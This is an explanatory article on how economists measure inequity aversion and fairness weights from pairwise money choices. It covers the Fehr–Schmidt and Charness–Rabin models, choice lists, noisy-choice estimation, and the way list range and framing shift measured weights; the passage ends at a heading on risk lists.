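# How framing and the choice of options affect measured inequity aversion and fairness weights

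## What are inequity aversion and fairness weights?

Inequity aversion is a chooser's dislike of gaps between their own payoff and another person's. Economists measure it with small decisions about money. In a typical one, a person chooses between 20 for themselves and nothing for a stranger, written (20, 0), and 13 for each, written (13, 13). Someone who cares only about their own money takes the 20, so choosing (13, 13) means giving up 7. Economists try to estimate a fairness weight from sacrifices like this one. A fairness weight is how much a chooser values equality or another person's payoff, relative to their own payoff or to the total.

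A single choice isn't enough to identify a person's motive or measure its strength. Choosing (13, 13) over (20, 0) closes a gap of 20, but it also raises the poorer person's payoff from 0 to 13 and the total from 20 to 26. Someone might choose it because they dislike gaps, want to help whoever has least, or want more money paid out overall. The choice also gives only a bound, since it shows that the person would pay at least 7 but not whether they would pay 9. To turn choices into a number, a researcher needs a formula for what the person might care about and enough choices to estimate its parameters.

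Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, reviewed three decades of research on social preferences and concluded that a large majority of people care in some way about others' payoffs. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, note that some theoretical work uses particular sets of estimates of these preferences as a benchmark and derives policy recommendations from them.

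### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

Most of this research starts from a formula that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed. For two people, the chooser's utility (a score that ranks outcomes from worse to better) is

U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0)

The first term is the chooser's own payoff. The second is a penalty for having less than the other person, where α (alpha) is the utility lost per unit of the gap. The third is a penalty for having more, where β (beta) is the utility lost per unit. Each "max" equals the gap when the gap is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one penalty applies at a time, and neither applies when the payoffs are equal.

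A person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 values an equal split, (8, 8), at 8. The pair (10, 6) puts them 4 ahead and is worth 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 9. The pair (6, 10) puts them 4 behind and is worth 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. So this person dislikes being ahead, but would still choose (10, 6) over the equal split to get the extra 2.

In the opening choice, (20, 0) is worth 20 − 20β and (13, 13) is worth 13, so the chooser prefers the equal pair if β is above 0.35. The choice therefore shows only whether β is above or below 0.35, and only if the formula correctly describes what the person cares about. It shows nothing about α, because the chooser is never behind.

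Fehr and Schmidt call inequity aversion "self-centered" because people in their model compare themselves with others but do not mind inequality among those others. They treat equal payoffs as the equitable outcome. This is natural enough in a laboratory, where strangers arrive as equals and the experimenter assigns their roles at random. They concede that the right point of comparison is generally an empirical question and that it results from complicated social comparisons.

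Fehr and Schmidt also restrict the two parameters. They first assume α ≥ β, which means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They present this as a social version of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than gains, and cite earlier studies in which people's rankings of outcomes showed a stronger dislike of being behind. They also assume 0 ≤ β < 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, since the transfer costs 1 dollar and shrinks the gap by 2. Fehr and Schmidt exclude β = 1 because the person would then be willing to throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, which they find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person who is behind with α = 4 will give up a dollar if this takes 1.25 dollars from the other person, and Fehr and Schmidt think some people in bargaining experiments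 are like that.

The lower limit on β has a weaker basis. A negative β describes someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt say they believe such people exist, but leave them out because they hardly affect the outcomes of the games under study. A negative α describes someone who, when behind, is glad to see the other person gain even more.

Both assumptions fit some people badly. *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010) estimated both parameters for each of 61 people and found that 23 of them had a β larger than their α. About one in ten preferred (20, 0) to (20, 20), denying the stranger 20 pounds that would have cost them nothing. Among the published estimates of α that Nunnari and Pozzi collected, 57 of 145 were zero or negative, although the average is positive. The formula still works when the parameters are not positive,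 but the preference it describes then needs a different name.

### The same preference as a weight on the other person

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, write the chooser's utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs, with a weight that depends on who has more:

U = (1 − ρ)·own + ρ·other, when the chooser is ahead

U = (1 − σ)·own + σ·other, when the chooser is behind

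Here ρ (rho) and σ (sigma) are the weights on the other person's payoff. For two people, this is the Fehr–Schmidt formula rearranged. When the chooser is ahead, own − β(own − other) equals (1 − β)·own + β·other, so ρ = β. When the chooser is behind, own − α(other − own) equals (1 + α)·own − α·other, so σ = −α, which means that a dislike of being behind is a negative weight on the payoff of someone who has more.

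Sign conventions differ between studies. In their review, for instance, Fehr and Charness use α for the weight that Charness and Rabin call σ, so an inequity-averse person has a negative α. From here on, α is always the Fehr–Schmidt penalty, which is positive for people who dislike being behind.

The signs of the two parameters sort people into recognisable types:

| Type | α | β | When behind | When ahead |
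|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | ignores the other's payoff | ignores the other's payoff |
| Inequity averse | positive | positive | would pay to lower it | would pay to raise it |
| Competitive or spiteful | positive | negative | would pay to lower it | would pay to lower it |
| Concerned with total welfare | negative | positive | would pay to raise it | would pay to raise it |
| Inequality seeking | negative | negative | would pay to raise it | would pay to lower it |

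"Would pay" means "would pay something, if the price were low enough". The fourth row is where Charness and Rabin disagree with Fehr and Schmidt. In one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, people chose between 400 for each person and a pair that gave the chooser 375 and the other person 750. Half chose the unequal pair, giving up 25 and falling far behind so that someone who would otherwise have had the same amount as them could gain 350. No one with a positive α would do that, but a σ of just 0.07 is enough to produce it. Charness and Rabin argue that the games economists had mostly studied could not have shown this, because the helpful choices in those games also reduced inequality.

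Their full formula has a third parameter, which lowers the weight on the other person's payoff if that person has behaved badly. The parameters α and β describe attitudes to outcomes, but if a chooser is angry and the formula leaves anger out, the estimate of α will also reflect that anger.

### A judge with nothing at stake

Both formulas describe a person who is one of the two being paid. Someone who divides money among other people has no "own" payoff to weigh, so α and β do not apply. Such a judge may instead have inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal distributions as such. Economists describe it with a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's payoffs into one score for the whole distribution. One such rule adds up the payoffs, and another counts only the payoff of the worst-off person.

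The power mean contains both. With n people who count equally and have positive payoffs u₁ to uₙ, it is

M = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

and everything depends on p. At p = 1 the score is the ordinary average, which ranks distributions just as their sums do. As p falls, low payoffs count for more. At p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, the score is the geometric mean, which depends on the payoffs multiplied together. As p goes to minus infinity, the score becomes the payoff of the worst-off person. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, who study how to recover p from a policy maker's past decisions, note that only this family satisfies a set of reasonable conditions. One is that the identity of the people makes no difference, and another is that changing the unit of measurement leaves the ranking alone.

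Suppose a judge must choose between (16, 4) and (9, 9) for two strangers. The unequal pair has the larger total, 20 against 18. At p = 1 the pairs score 10 and 9, so the judge picks the unequal one. At p = 0 they score 8 and 9, so the judge picks the equal one. They tie at p = 0.5, where the score of (16, 4) is found by averaging the square roots, 4 and 2, and squaring the result to get 9. The role of p for the judge is roughly that of β for a chooser who is ahead, and one choice again gives only a bound on p.

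Adding the same amount to every payoff never changes a Fehr–Schmidt ranking, but it can change a ranking under the other kind of formula, and this difference matters for measurement. If each stranger gets 10 more, the pairs become (26, 14) and (19, 19). The gap within each pair is unchanged, but the judge with p = 0.5 is no longer indifferent, because the unequal pair now scores about 19.5 and the equal pair 19.

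### The basic tasks

In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money between themselves and another person, who has no say. Dictators give away about 20% on average, according to Fehr and Charness. The game measures β poorly. If every unit given up goes to the other person, the Fehr–Schmidt formula implies that anyone with β below 0.5 keeps everything and anyone with β above 0.5 splits equally. The gift therefore shows at most whether a person's β is above or below 0.5, and the many dictators who give an amount between zero and half do not fit the linear formula.

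In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Fehr and Schmidt report that most offers lie between 40% and 50% of the sum, that hardly any fall below 20% and that responders often reject low ones. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money but costs the proposer more, so a responder with a positive α will reject offers that are low enough. With 20 to divide, a responder with α = 0.5 rejects anything below 5. Charness and Rabin object that a low offer is also an insult. The responder may be retaliating, and rejections in this game can't be used to separate that motive from a dislike of being behind.

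A choice list is a series of pairwise choices in which one option improves step by step. Blanco and colleagues used a list with 21 rows. One option was always (20, 0), and the other rose from (0, 0) to (20, 20) in steps of 1. A person with steady preferences starts by choosing (20, 0) and switches once to the equal pair. The row where they switch, called the switching point, narrows β to a small interval, whereas a single choice gives only a bound. The opening choice between (20, 0) and (13, 13) is one row of this list, and 62% of the participants had switched to the equal pair by the row before it.

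In a spectator task, a person chooses between payoffs for other people, such as (16, 4) and (9, 9), with no money of their own at stake. This removes self-interest from the decision, which makes the task useful for studying how people trade off equality against the total payoff. However, it cannot show how much of their own money people would give up for more equality or a higher total.

### Choice sets and frames

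People behave differently in different tasks, but this alone is not evidence against a stable α and β. Fehr and Charness describe responders who would reject any offer under 40% in an ordinary ultimatum game. When two of them compete for an offer of 3%, their weights are the same, but each accepts if they expect the other to accept, because rejecting no longer prevents the unequal outcome.

The choice set is all the options a person can choose from in a given decision. A choice-set effect is a change in the measured preference between the same options when other options are added, removed or shifted. Suppose the person who took (13, 13) over (20, 0) is later offered (17, 5) as well. Taking (17, 5) would be consistent with their earlier choice, since they may simply like it best. But if they now take (20, 0), their ranking of the original two options has reversed, even though the payoffs of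 both are unchanged. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the preference between two options does not depend on which others are available. The assumption is built into the Fehr–Schmidt formula, which computes the utility of (13, 13) from those two payoffs alone.

A framing effect occurs when the way options are presented changes what people choose, even though the payoffs stay the same. For example, one screen might label (13, 13) as "sharing" and another as "giving up 7". In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated reversals of preference in choices about money, both real and hypothetical, and about the loss of human lives. They treat consistency as a basic requirement of rational choice, meaning that preferences should not reverse when only the frame changes.

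Choice lists slightly blur the boundary between framing effects and choice-set effects. Strictly, each row is a separate decision between two options, and Blanco and colleagues paid participants for at most one row, drawn at random, so the other rows should be irrelevant. But participants see the whole list. If starting it at (10, 10) moves their switching point, that is a choice-set effect, because the change is in the options around the row rather than its wording.

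Either effect is a problem for a number that is meant to describe a person. Someone who is indifferent between (20, 0) and (13, 13) has a β of 0.35. If a different list or label makes them indifferent at (11, 11), the same calculation gives 0.45. The person has not become more averse to being ahead, and neither figure is obviously the true one. Two studies could then report different weights for identical populations because they used different lists.

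No utility function defined only on payoffs can account for a framing effect, because the payoffs have not changed. A choice-set effect, however, could reflect a considered view of fairness, since people may judge what is fair partly by what else was possible. Fehr and Schmidt leave open where the point of comparison comes from. Someone who judges fairness this way might be consistent by their own standards, but their β would depend on both the person and the set of options, so a researcher who applied it to a different set would predict the wrong choices.

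## How is a fairness weight calculated from pairwise choices?

To calculate a fairness weight, a researcher finds two options that a person values equally, writes out the utility of each, sets the two utilities equal and solves for the unknown parameter. People usually can't say exactly where they become indifferent, so the researcher infers that point from choices on either side of it. Researchers usually use choices, but some ask for ratings of satisfaction instead.

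### Switching points

On Blanco and colleagues' list for β, the Fehr–Schmidt formula makes (20, 0) worth 20 − 20β and the equal pair (x, x) worth x. The two are equal when

β = 1 − x/20

Someone who prefers (20, 0) to (13, 13) but (14, 14) to (20, 0) is indifferent between (20, 0) and (x, x) for some x between 13 and 14, so their β lies between 0.30 and 0.35. Blanco and colleagues take the midpoint, 13.5, and record β as 0.325. Each row covers a β range of 0.05, so the list is equally precise throughout.

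Researchers have to assign β by convention to people who never switch. Two of the 61 participants chose (0, 0) over (20, 0), giving up 20 pounds to remove the gap. Their β is at least 1, and Blanco and colleagues recorded it as 1. They recorded a β of zero for the six who chose (20, 0) even over (20, 20). Those six participants' choices suggest spite, but anyone who uses the recorded values will count them as selfish.

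For α, Blanco and colleagues used the responder's side of an ultimatum game over 20 pounds. Each participant marked, for every whole-pound offer from 0 to 20, whether they would accept it. Accepting an offer s below 10 leaves the responder behind by 20 − 2s, so it is worth s − α(20 − 2s), and rejecting is worth zero. At indifference, then,

α = s/(20 − 2s)

Someone who rejects an offer of 4 and accepts 5 has an α between 4/12 (0.33) and 5/10 (0.5). The midpoint offer of 4.5 gives an α of 0.41.

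The α values on this list are much less evenly spaced. Raising the offer from 1 to 2 raises α from 0.06 to 0.13, while raising it from 8 to 9 raises α from 2 to 4.5. As the offer approaches 10, the gap between the two players' payoffs shrinks to zero and α goes to infinity. Eight participants rejected every offer below 10, and Blanco and colleagues recorded an α of 4.5 for each of them, the smallest value their choices allow. They account for about half of the study's average α, which Nunnari and Pozzi give as 1.18. The study's own tests mostly use the ranking of participants, so capping α at 4.5 doesn't harm them, but the cap does affect any theoretical work that uses the average.

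Both calculations need a single switching point. Eleven of the original 72 participants lacked one on at least one list. Blanco and colleagues excluded these participants after checking that including them at their highest and lowest possible values did not change which results were significant.

Fehr and Schmidt originally worked out β from proposers' offers in ultimatum games. Blanco and colleagues avoid this because an offer also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to reject. Given the responders in their sample, even a proposer with a β of zero would have done best to offer half.

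Charness and Rabin object that a responder who rejects 4 may also be retaliating, because the proposer could have offered 10. The calculation counts either motive as α. Fehr and Schmidt accept this and say their parameters can also stand in for a concern about intentions. The list for β doesn't have this problem, because the person who gets nothing in (20, 0) has done nothing to provoke retaliation. So α and β from the same person may measure different motives. Nunnari and Pozzi compared 40 articles and found a pattern that fits this reading. Estimates of α are higher, and estimates of β lower, in games where both people act than in individual decisions.

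Seven participants also said they would reject certain offers above 10, which would have put them ahead. The formula implies a β above 1 for anyone who does this, yet only two participants had a β of at least 1 on the other list. Blanco and colleagues point out that almost nobody could expect such an offer, so participants could say they would reject it without expecting to lose money.

### The Equality Equivalence Test

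In *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, Kerschbamer (2015) proposed the Equality Equivalence Test, which looks for the unequal payoff pairs that a person values as much as a given equal pair. The other person makes no choices, so there is nothing to retaliate against, and the test needs no utility formula.

The test consists of two short lists. In an experiment in Innsbruck in 2009, Kerschbamer had people choose in every row between (10, 10) euros and one of these unequal pairs:

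| Row | Chooser behind | Chooser ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 13) | (8, 7) |
| 2 | (9, 13) | (9, 7) |
| 3 | (10, 13) | (10, 7) |
| 4 | (11, 13) | (11, 7) |
| 5 | (12, 13) | (12, 7) |

Within a list only the chooser's own payoff changes, so anyone who prefers more money to less switches at most once, from the equal pair to the unequal one. The score for each list depends on the row in which they first choose the unequal pair. The x-score, for the list where the chooser is behind, is 3.5 minus that row's number. The y-score, for the list where the chooser is ahead, is the row's number minus 3.5. Someone who never chooses the unequal pair counts as switching in row 6. On either list, a positive score means goodwill towards the other person and a negative score means ill will.

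Someone who switches in row 4 when behind and in row 5 when ahead has an x-score of −0.5 and a y-score of 1.5. They turned down (10, 13) for (10, 10), denying the other person 3 euros they could have given at no cost. They also turned down (11, 7) for (10, 10), giving up 1 euro so that the other person would get 3 more. Together, these choices fit the pattern of inequality aversion. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, they put α between 0 and 0.5 and β between 0.25 and 0.4.

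The classification itself works without those weights. Suppose someone takes (9, 13) over (10, 10). They must like (10, 13) even better, since it pays them a euro more and leaves the other payoff alone. So they prefer (10, 13) to (10, 10), which means that they welcome the other person's gain even though it puts them behind. Kerschbamer assumes that this attitude keeps its sign in every pair where the person is behind, and makes the same assumption for pairs where they are ahead. Three possible attitudes on each side give nine types:

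| | Ahead: would lower the other's payoff | Ahead: indifferent to it | Ahead: would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behind: would raise it** | inequality seeking | "kiss-up" | altruistic, or concerned with total welfare |
| **Behind: indifferent to it** | "kick-down" | selfish | maximin (cares about the lower payoff) |
| **Behind: would lower it** | spiteful | envious | inequality averse |

Four choices, two on each list, are enough to assign a type. On each list, the chooser's own payoff is just below 10 in one choice and just above 10 in the other. Holzmeister and Kerschbamer (2019), in *oTree*, include this short version in their software for running the test.

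Indifference is hard to detect. A selfish person doesn't care which option they get in row 3 and may choose either, so a score of 0.5 or −0.5 is consistent with selfishness as well as with mild goodwill or ill will. In Innsbruck, 45 of the 92 people with consistent answers had such scores on both lists, but they were not necessarily all selfish. With steps of 1 euro and a gap of 3 euros, this group can include anyone who would pay less than a third of a euro to change the other person's payoff by one euro. Smaller steps or a larger gap would narrow the group.

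Goodwill on both sides was the most common pattern, found in 61 of the 92 participants, and only 22 had scores that fit inequality aversion of any strength. Kerschbamer warns against generalising from these results, since students seem to care less about equality than other people do. Fewer than a third of his participants turned down (10, 13) for (10, 10), though doing so was free. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, about 69% of Blanco and colleagues' participants rejected an offer of 4 pounds out of 20, giving up 4 pounds to take 16 from the proposer. The samples and the gaps differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that retaliation makes up a good part of the α that researchers calculate from rejections.

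### Estimating weights from noisy choices

Researchers who work with switching points usually discard people who contradict themselves. Statistical estimation can keep them, because it treats each choice as partly random. The usual model makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))/μ))

Here μ (mu) is the noise parameter, measured in the same units as the payoffs. If A and B are equally good, the person picks A half the time. If A is better by μ, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3μ, 95% of the time. For any values of α, β and μ, the model gives a probability for every choice in the data. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the data, and a computer searches for the parameter values that make it highest. Developers use the same curve, with a learned score in place of U,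 to train reward models, which predict which AI output people will prefer.

Repeated choices between the same two options can't separate preference from noise. Suppose someone picks (13, 13) over (20, 0) in 73% of trials. The utility difference, 20β − 7, must then equal the noise parameter μ. A fairness weight β of 0.4 with a μ of 1 fits this result, but so does a β of 0.55 with a μ of 4. Adding a second pair determines both values. If the same person is split evenly between (11, 11) and (20, 0), then 20β = 9, so β is 0.45 and μ is 2.

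Choices can't determine the absolute level or scale of utility, however many pairs a person answers. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the differences unchanged, and doubling both the utilities and μ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by letting one unit of the chooser's own payoff count as one unit of utility. More pairs like (20, 0) against (13, 13) also provide no information about α and can't separate a dislike of gaps from a taste for large totals. To separate the two, the researcher has to include pairs in which these motives favor different options. Choosing (9, 13) over (10, 10), for example, raises the total but widens the gap.

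When a researcher fits one set of weights to many people, the noise parameter μ also captures differences in their preferences. Blanco and colleagues fitted one set to all 61 participants across four games and found α = 0.91, β = 0.38 and μ = 13.16. With that much noise, an option worth 5 pounds more than the alternative is chosen only 59% of the time. Few individuals can be that erratic, but in a pooled model, two people with firm and opposite preferences look like one person who chooses inconsistently.

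The choice of data probably inflated μ further. Blanco and colleagues used only the two answers around the switching point in each list, reasoning that these determine a consistent person's other answers. That is true for one person, but in the pooled data each person contributes one choice of (20, 0) and one choice of an equal pair only a pound away, so the answers look close to a coin toss at every x. The omitted choices that nearly everyone agrees on would have shown much less noise.

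Fairness weights can be estimated separately for each person, but this takes many choices from each. A mixture model instead sorts people into a few types and estimates each type's weights at the same time. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) used a mixture model in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* and found three types. None was purely selfish, although a type is a group average and can still contain selfish individuals. Their model also has terms for returning kindness and unkindness. These terms can separate retaliation from the fairness weights, but only if the data include both choices made after the other person has acted and choices where they have done nothing.

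Nunnari and Pozzi combined all these kinds of estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and found averages of 0.47 for α (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and 0.33 for β (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40).

### Letting the answers choose the next question

A 21-row list includes more questions than necessary, because once someone has chosen (20, 0) over (10, 10), the rows with smaller equal pairs are redundant unless the person made a mistake. In an adaptive procedure, each question depends on the previous answers. The simplest version starts in the middle of the list and halves the remaining range with each question, which locates the switching point in at most five questions.

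With halving, a mistaken first answer permanently rules out the half that contains the person's true weight. The more careful version starts with a probability for each possible weight. It then picks the question whose answer should narrow those probabilities most, which is one where the likely weights lead to different choices. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and repeats. Suppose a person's β is either 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability, and μ is 2. Offered (12, 12) against (20, 0), they would pick the equal pair 27% of the time if β is 0.3 and 73% of the time if it is 0.5. If they pick the equal pair, the probability that β is 0.5 rises from 50% to 73%. If they pick it again when asked a second time, the probability rises to 88%. Offering (2, 2) instead of (12, 12) would be nearly useless, because they would almost always take the 20 with either β.

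Adaptive questions save time, but they give participants a reason to misreport. Someone who refuses (10, 10) will next see a more generous equal pair, perhaps (15, 15). If the experimenter pays out one question at random, a person who would accept (10, 10) may do better by refusing it. Adaptive questions also show different people different pairs. If a person's answers depend on the other pairs they have seen, part of the difference between two people's weights will come from the questions they were asked.

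### Impartial weights

To find a spectator's p, the researcher varies how much one stranger must lose for another to gain. Suppose the spectator can leave two strangers with (25, 1) or switch to (y, 4). The poorer stranger gains 3 in every row. The richer one loses 3 when y is 22, and the loss grows as y falls. Under the power mean, the spectator is indifferent when

25^p + 1^p = y^p + 4^p

At y = 16 the solution is p = 0.5, because the square roots on each side add up to 6 (5 + 1 and 4 + 2). A spectator with this p will accept a loss of up to 9 for the richer stranger in return for the gain of 3. (Setting p to 0 also satisfies the equation for any y, since any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so the researcher has to discard that solution.) A spectator with p = 1 accepts no loss above 3. A spectator whose p really is 0 compares the products of the payoffs and accepts a y as low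 as 6.25, a loss of 18.75. As with β, real choices give an interval. Someone who makes the switch at y = 17 but not at y = 15 has a p between about 0.45 and 0.56.

*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (Heufer, Shachat and Xu, 2022) summarises a similar experiment by Hong and colleagues (2015). One member of each group of three received a fixed fee and divided money between a richer and a poorer position for the other two. Each unit given to the poorer position reduced the richer one by between 1 and 10 units. Hong and colleagues fitted a function of the same form as the power mean, and the estimated p was above 0 for about 60% of participants. These participants spent less on the poorer position as helping it became more expensive.

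### Separating inequality aversion from risk aversion

Another way to make a judge impartial is to include them in the distribution but hide which position they will have. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, the judge is equally likely to get each position. But the judge now has money at stake, so someone who prefers (9, 9) to (16, 4) may dislike inequality or may just not want to risk getting the 4.

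Heufer and colleagues separate the two motives by asking each question twice. In the distribution problem, a participant chooses a low and a high amount, and a coin toss decides which one they receive and which goes to another participant. In the portfolio problem, the participant chooses from the same options and a coin toss again decides which amount they receive, but no one else is involved. The participant's own prospects are the same in both problems, so someone who cares only about their own money should choose the same way each time.

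The options satisfy q·low + high = z, where q is the number of units the high amount loses for each unit added to the low one. With q = 2 and z = 110, someone might pick a low amount of 20 and a high amount of 70 for their own portfolio, but 30 and 50 when another person gets whichever amount they don't. Caution about their own money explains the low amount of 20. The extra 10 reflects a taste for equality, and they gave up 10 of the total to get it. Someone who instead picks a smaller low amount when another person is involved is putting the total ahead of equality.

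Ninety-two students at Xiamen University in China answered 40 such pairs of problems, with q ranging from 1 to 5. On average, they set the low amount at nearly the same level in the distribution problems (30.26) and the portfolio problems (30.38), but many individuals treated the two differently. Twenty-four participants reliably gave more to the low position when another person was involved, and 17 reliably gave less. At a 5% significance level, chance would produce only four or five such cases. One participant took large risks in the portfolio problems but divided the money almost equally in the distribution problems.

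In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Frignani and Ponti (2012) gave the two tasks to different people and found similar choices in both. They concluded that attitudes to risk largely determine what people choose behind the veil. Heufer and colleagues reply that this design could not have detected opposite preferences that cancel out.

Heufer and colleagues had no such clear result for the other 51 participants. Some of them may care only about their own money, while others answered too erratically for a difference to show. When the researchers compared the shapes of people's preferences instead of their average choices, only 17% looked the same in both tasks, and another 22% could not be classified. They also found no significant difference between the portfolio choices of the three groups. This suggests that caution with one's own money has little to do with a taste for equality, although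 failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none.

### What each method takes for granted

The switching-point formulas assume that each extra pound of inequality lowers utility by the same amount. Every row of the β list includes (20, 0), so the result describes a gap of 20, and applying it to a gap of 2 is an extrapolation. According to Nunnari and Pozzi, Bellemare and colleagues (2008) let the effect of each extra pound vary by adding squared gaps to the formula.

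Kerschbamer doesn't need that assumption to assign a type, but he does assume that attitudes can change sign only at equality. He concedes that someone might find it fair to have 20% more than others but unfair to have 30% more, and the test would misdescribe that person. The intensity scores also depend on the size of the gap, so one person may score as more generous than another when the gap is small and less generous when it is large. Researchers have since directly examined how the test's results depend on its payoffs.

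The logistic model assumes that all the randomness in people's choices comes from how they compare utilities, and it usually assumes the same amount of randomness for every pair. But people may find some pairs harder to compare than others, or their α and β may fluctuate from one choice to the next. Models that make other assumptions about the randomness can yield different weights from the same choices.

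For a spectator, the calculation depends on what counts as a person's payoff. Indifference between (25, 1) and (16, 4) implies a p of 0.5 if the spectator thinks only about the money in the experiment, but a p of about −0.2 if they assume that each stranger already has 10. We can't tell from the choices alone which the spectator had in mind. Heufer and colleagues' subtraction is valid only if people treat a gamble the same way whether or not it also decides another person's payoff. Most of the studies they cite find that people do when both win or lose together, but two found otherwise. Behind the veil, the two people don't win or lose together, because one person's good luck is the other's bad luck.

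All these calculations also assume that a person's answer to one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs they see. Kerschbamer suggests showing the pairs one at a time in random order as an alternative to a list, but participants may still remember earlier pairs.

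## Does the range of options on a list change the measured aversion?

The range of options on a list changes the measured aversion when people answer by choosing. He and Wu (2016), in *Choice set, relative income, and inequity aversion*, varied the rows on their lists so that some lists covered higher values of α or β than others. Measured α and β both moved in the same direction as the range. Lists with a wider range also produced more variation in the measured weights.

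In other treatments, He and Wu kept the absolute gap between the two payoffs fixed and changed its size relative to the payoffs. For example, the gap is 10 in both (20, 10) and (100, 90), but it is half of the richer person's payoff in the first pair and a tenth in the second. A smaller relative gap raised measured β and left α unchanged. He and Wu recommend that researchers control for both the choice set and the relative gap. Their participants were adults from outside the student pools most such studies use, though Nunnari and Pozzi do not class them as representative of any population.

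He and Wu's abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Published lists allow a rough estimate of how far a shift in range could move a weight, and that estimate depends on why the weight moves.

### Truncation and attraction to the middle

Shifting a list can change a measured weight through truncation, even if people would make the same choice in every row that both lists share. Blanco and colleagues' list for β offers choices between (20, 0) and (x, x), and someone with a β of 0.6 switches to the equal pair at x = 8. If the list starts at x = 10 instead, this person takes the equal pair in every row, and the researcher learns only that β is at least 0.5. If the researcher records 0.5, the person's measured weight is lower than it would be on the original list.

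The range of the list could affect the estimates for many people. In Blanco and colleagues' sample, 62% had chosen the equal pair by x = 12. If the list had started at (12, 12), the researchers would have learned only that these people's β was at least 0.4, and could not have calculated even the median.

Attraction to the middle, by contrast, changes what people choose. Someone without a firm view may switch halfway down whatever list they get. When x runs from 0 to 20, they switch at 10, which gives a β of 0.5. When x runs from 10 to 20, they switch at 15, which gives 0.25. They therefore accept (12, 12) on the long list but refuse it on the short one.

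Either mechanism would produce He and Wu's main result. Moving a range upwards raises the recorded weight of anyone who falls below the new lowest value, and it reveals high weights that the old list cut off. It also raises the middle of the list, so people drawn to the middle would switch at a higher weight. The result on variation is also consistent with both mechanisms. A wider list cuts off fewer weights, so more of the real differences between people show up. If people tend to pick a position on the list, such as a third of the way down, those positions are also further apart in β on a wider list. The result does rule out everyone switching exactly in the middle, since no list would then show any variation.

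To tell truncation from a pull toward the middle, a researcher needs to compare choices in the rows that both lists contain. Suppose half the participants, chosen at random, get the list from 0 to 20 and the rest get the list from 10 to 20. If only truncation is at work, the share choosing (13, 13) over (20, 0) will be the same in both groups apart from chance, and so will the shares in the other common rows. If people are drawn to the middle, fewer will choose (13, 13) on the short list. Comparing the groups' average β would not be enough, because both mechanisms lower it. A cluster of people switching near the middle of a list would also have to move when the list changes, because their true weights might lie near the middle of that one list.

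### What a halfway switch implies

Diaz, Houser and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction*, take He and Wu's result as evidence against a particular pair of lists, the choice menus in *Inequity aversion revisited* by Yang, Onderstal and Schram (2016). In the α menu, people choose between (y, 150) and (100, 260). In the β menu, they choose between (y, 90) and (170, 50). In both, y falls by 10 from one row to the next. Setting the Fehr–Schmidt utilities equal gives

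α = (100 − y)/(10 + y)

β = (170 − y)/(210 − y)

and so each row corresponds to one value of the weight:

| Row | y in the α menu | α | y in the β menu | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | −0.19 | 185 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 115 | −0.12 | 175 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 105 | −0.04 | 165 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 95 | 0.05 | 155 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.16 | 145 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 75 | 0.29 | 135 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 65 | 0.47 | 125 | 0.53 |
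| 8 | 55 | 0.69 | 115 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 45 | 1.00 | 105 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 35 | 1.44 | 95 | 0.65 |

People usually start with the option that contains y and abandon it as y falls. The longer they hold on, the higher their weight.

Someone who switches halfway down both menus, between rows 5 and 6, gets an α of about 0.23 and a β of about 0.43. So a person who ignores the payoffs and always switches at the midpoint appears to mind being ahead more than being behind. Diaz and colleagues report that β was larger than α for 48% of Yang and colleagues' participants, compared with 38% of Blanco and colleagues'. The layout of the menus may explain some of that 48%.

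Now suppose the first three rows of the α menu were removed and three were added at the end, so that y ran from 95 down to 5. The same halfway switch would give an α of about 0.85, nearly four times as high. This is an extreme case because it assumes that the person ignores the payoffs. But even a weaker tendency to switch near the middle could matter for α, because its values are far apart near the end of the list.

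Truncation alone could also produce large differences between studies. Yang and colleagues' menu can distinguish values of α only up to 1.44, while Blanco and colleagues' ultimatum game can distinguish them up to 4.5. If the eight people in Blanco and colleagues' sample with an α of 4.5 were recorded at 1.44 instead, the sample's average would fall from 1.18 to about 0.78.

The two instruments also differ in the lowest α they can measure. Yang and colleagues' menu can measure a negative α, but an ultimatum list can't, because accepting an offer of nothing shows only that α is zero or less. Nunnari and Pozzi report a raw average α of 0.63 in games and 0.12 in individual choices. If many of the games can't measure a negative α, part of that difference could come from the range of the lists rather than from retaliation.

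### Deleting rows from lists about risk

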